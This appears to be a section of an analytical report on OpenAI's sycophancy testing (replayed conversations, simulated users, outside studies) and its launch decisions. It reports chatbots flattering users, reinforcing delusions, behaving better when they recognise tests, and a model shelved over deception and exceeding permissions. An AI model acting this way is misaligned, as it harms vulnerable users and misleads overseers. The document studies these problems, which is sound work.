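OpenAI says replay can be used for any behavior, and it has had a way to score sycophancy since GPT-5, so it could combine the two. For HH, this would have meant taking conversations people had held with GG, having HH write the next reply, and counting how often it flattered the user. The expert testers could also have read the replies, which would have given them examples to show the people deciding on the launch.

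Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%), but it recognized traditional evaluations almost every time. Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so a model could be candid on prepared prompts and still flatter its users.

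Replay is already part of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer prohibited replies on mental health than GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method too much for a fair comparison. Without such checks, outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasts are improving.

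Outsiders also can't run the same test, because they don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations. OpenAI therefore tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of chats. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is too imprecise to detect a modest rise in sycophancy, but outsiders might be able to detect a large one this way without relying on OpenAI's figures.

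### Long conversations

All these methods mostly judge one reply at a time, while some of the worst reported cases developed over hours or weeks. Replay is especially limited because the old model wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation. Suppose each reply from the old model raises a user's confidence in a false belief by one point on a 100-point scale, and each reply from the candidate raises it by two. Replay would compare a single pair of replies and find a difference of one point, but after 40 replies the difference would be 40 points.

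Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns. But these experiments were preliminary and concerned how often individual bad replies occur, so they don't settle whether replay would detect a slow drift.

Real conversations can be very long. Researchers at Stanford collected the chat histories of 19 people, which contained more than 391,000 messages in almost 5,000 conversations, or about 80 messages per conversation, according to Newsbeast's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά της ΑΙ*, a Greek news report. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, affirmed what the user wrote in almost two thirds of their replies, and in nearly 38% they portrayed the user as especially important or gifted. OpenAI objected that the study covers a small number of cases selected because the users reported harm or delusions. That is a fair reason not to apply the percentages to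 ordinary users, but safety tests most need to cover people in such conversations.

To test longer exchanges, OpenAI has a program play a difficult user and respond to whatever the model writes. It then measures the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. The August 2026 card gives these results for the two new everyday models and the one they replaced.

| Topic of the simulated conversation | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
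|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI built these conversations around cases that its models handled badly, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. The card's table of contents lists no test for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run one internally, but the public can no longer compare sycophancy scores from one default model to the next.

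OpenAI describes only Sol's drop on self-harm as statistically significant. Sol's failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. By the usual standard, a difference that large would be significant unless the test had fewer than about 240 independent replies per model. A test that small cannot rule out a serious rise in emotional reliance.

A simulated user is also only an approximation of a person. It doesn't sleep badly, return the next morning or stop seeing its friends, so a twenty-turn simulation may miss effects that appear in a person's third week of use.

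### What outsiders have found

The figures for GPT-5's sycophancy and for replay all come from OpenAI. Independent researchers using other methods mostly agree that the newer models are less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London studied how chatbots' replies to delusional beliefs change as a conversation grows longer. They had five models talk to an invented user with symptoms of psychosis, according to 404 Media. Some models failed badly, including xAI's Grok, which answered in the same disordered style and encouraged the user to embrace the experience. Digital Trends reports that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

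Transluce's result is more recent and concerns the two kinds of harm that a test of single replies is most likely to miss. But neither result gives a rate for ordinary ChatGPT use. Delusions are also an extreme case, and a model may learn to stop agreeing that the radio is sending someone messages but still tell him that his quarrel with his sister is entirely her fault.

Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gave 11 models, including GPT-5, personal dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit, and compared the models' replies with those of Reddit's users. Hindustan Times reports that the models were nearly 50% more sycophantic than the humans. This is an average, so GPT-5 may have done better, but being less sycophantic than GPT-4o is a low standard. A comparison with friends and strangers, who also flatter people, may be more useful to someone deciding whom to ask for advice.

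*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some in ChatGPT itself and some through the API. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but results through the API were markedly different. If the researchers divided the conversations evenly, each model had only 14 in each setting, too few for precise estimates. The difference between the settings still matters because most outside studies use the API.

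A recent OpenAI figure is hard to reconcile with the company's August card. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI said its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The August card gives 90.1% for Sol and 91.1% for Luna. Both sources may be correct, since the 99% may come from a later model or a different test.

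### Whether a bad result now stops a launch

OpenAI's most important promise, made in May 2025, was to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It would rely on rough measurements or testers' impressions if necessary. Several later decisions show how it has applied this policy.

The first sycophancy tests after the rollback came within months. On 15 August 2025, eight days after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI announced on X that it had made the model warmer after users complained that it felt too formal. It added that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures, so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were large enough to detect a small rise.

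A warm model can also pass a flattery test and still encourage people to depend on it. OpenAI later used this August version as the baseline for its October update, and reported that its work with the mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80% in the areas it covered, including emotional reliance. A sycophancy score alone would not have shown how much room the August version had for improvement in these areas.

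In the same month, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers, although it had just published a score showing that GPT-4o was almost three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. The decision can reasonably be defended, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and the people who chose it had used it before, so they had some idea what they were getting. But those who most wanted it back may have included the people most attached to its flattery. A rule that applies only to new models doesn't prevent the return of an old model that would fail it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, about six months after bringing it back.

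Pressure to increase use also continued. In October 2025, only weeks after that month's safer update, Turley declared a "Code Orange" that included a target of 5% more daily users. The target doesn't show that OpenAI weakened a safety check, since a company can also gain users by making a better product. But it gave the people responsible for ChatGPT a numerical goal for daily use, while OpenAI has never published a limit for sycophancy.

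A model can do worse than its predecessor on a safety test and still be launched. The fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of prohibited content, threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual material. OpenAI judged the second problem to be low severity and launched the model with a promise to improve both. In July 2026, replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more prohibited sexual content than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI concluded that the rate, 0.07% of replies, still met its safety standard. Such decisions can be sensible, since a company that runs dozens of tests will almost always find a worse score on at least one. But OpenAI has not disclosed what rate it allows, so outsiders can't tell whether a model met the existing standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

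The August 2026 update resembles the HH decision more closely, because OpenAI again gave more weight to a reassuring live test than to a worrying result from before the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in simulated conversations about self-harm had risen from 3.3% to 9.9% of replies. OpenAI released the update anyway, because experiments with live users had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

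OpenAI had better reasons this time, because the live experiment checked directly for harmful replies instead of relying on thumbs ratings or return visits. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so Sol may have become worse only in situations that are rare in practice.

Whether the live result was strong enough depends on how many replies were graded, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 prohibited replies on self-harm per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. If that is roughly the normal rate, OpenAI would have to grade about 216,000 replies per arm to detect a tripling with 80% power, and about 2.2 million to detect a 50% increase. ChatGPT has more than enough traffic for this, and an automated grader could grade the replies. If only a few thousand were graded, seeing no increase would be almost no evidence that the rate had not risen.

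The strongest evidence that a model's behavior can now stop a release involves faults other than sycophancy. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI based the decision on internal tests for deception and for whether the model did only what it had permission to do. Deception was on OpenAI's May 2025 list of concerns that could block a launch, so the decision fits that promise.

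But a model that exceeds its authority alarms almost everyone, including the customers who would pay for it. Sycophancy is a harder case because many users like it, and withholding a flattering model may slow the company's growth. OpenAI is not known to have withheld a model that users preferred for its flattery.

### Demands from the states

Newsbeast reports that in December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states wrote to a dozen AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They asked for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies and warned of possible legal action.

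The 42-state subpoena of June 2026 goes further because it covers internal records on both sycophancy and user retention. Those records might show whether OpenAI has a pass mark for sycophancy, or has ever weighed a bad score against a rise in return visits. The allegations in the eight state suits of October 2026 are unproven, like those in the earlier suits. As of mid-October, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law by releasing a sycophantic model.
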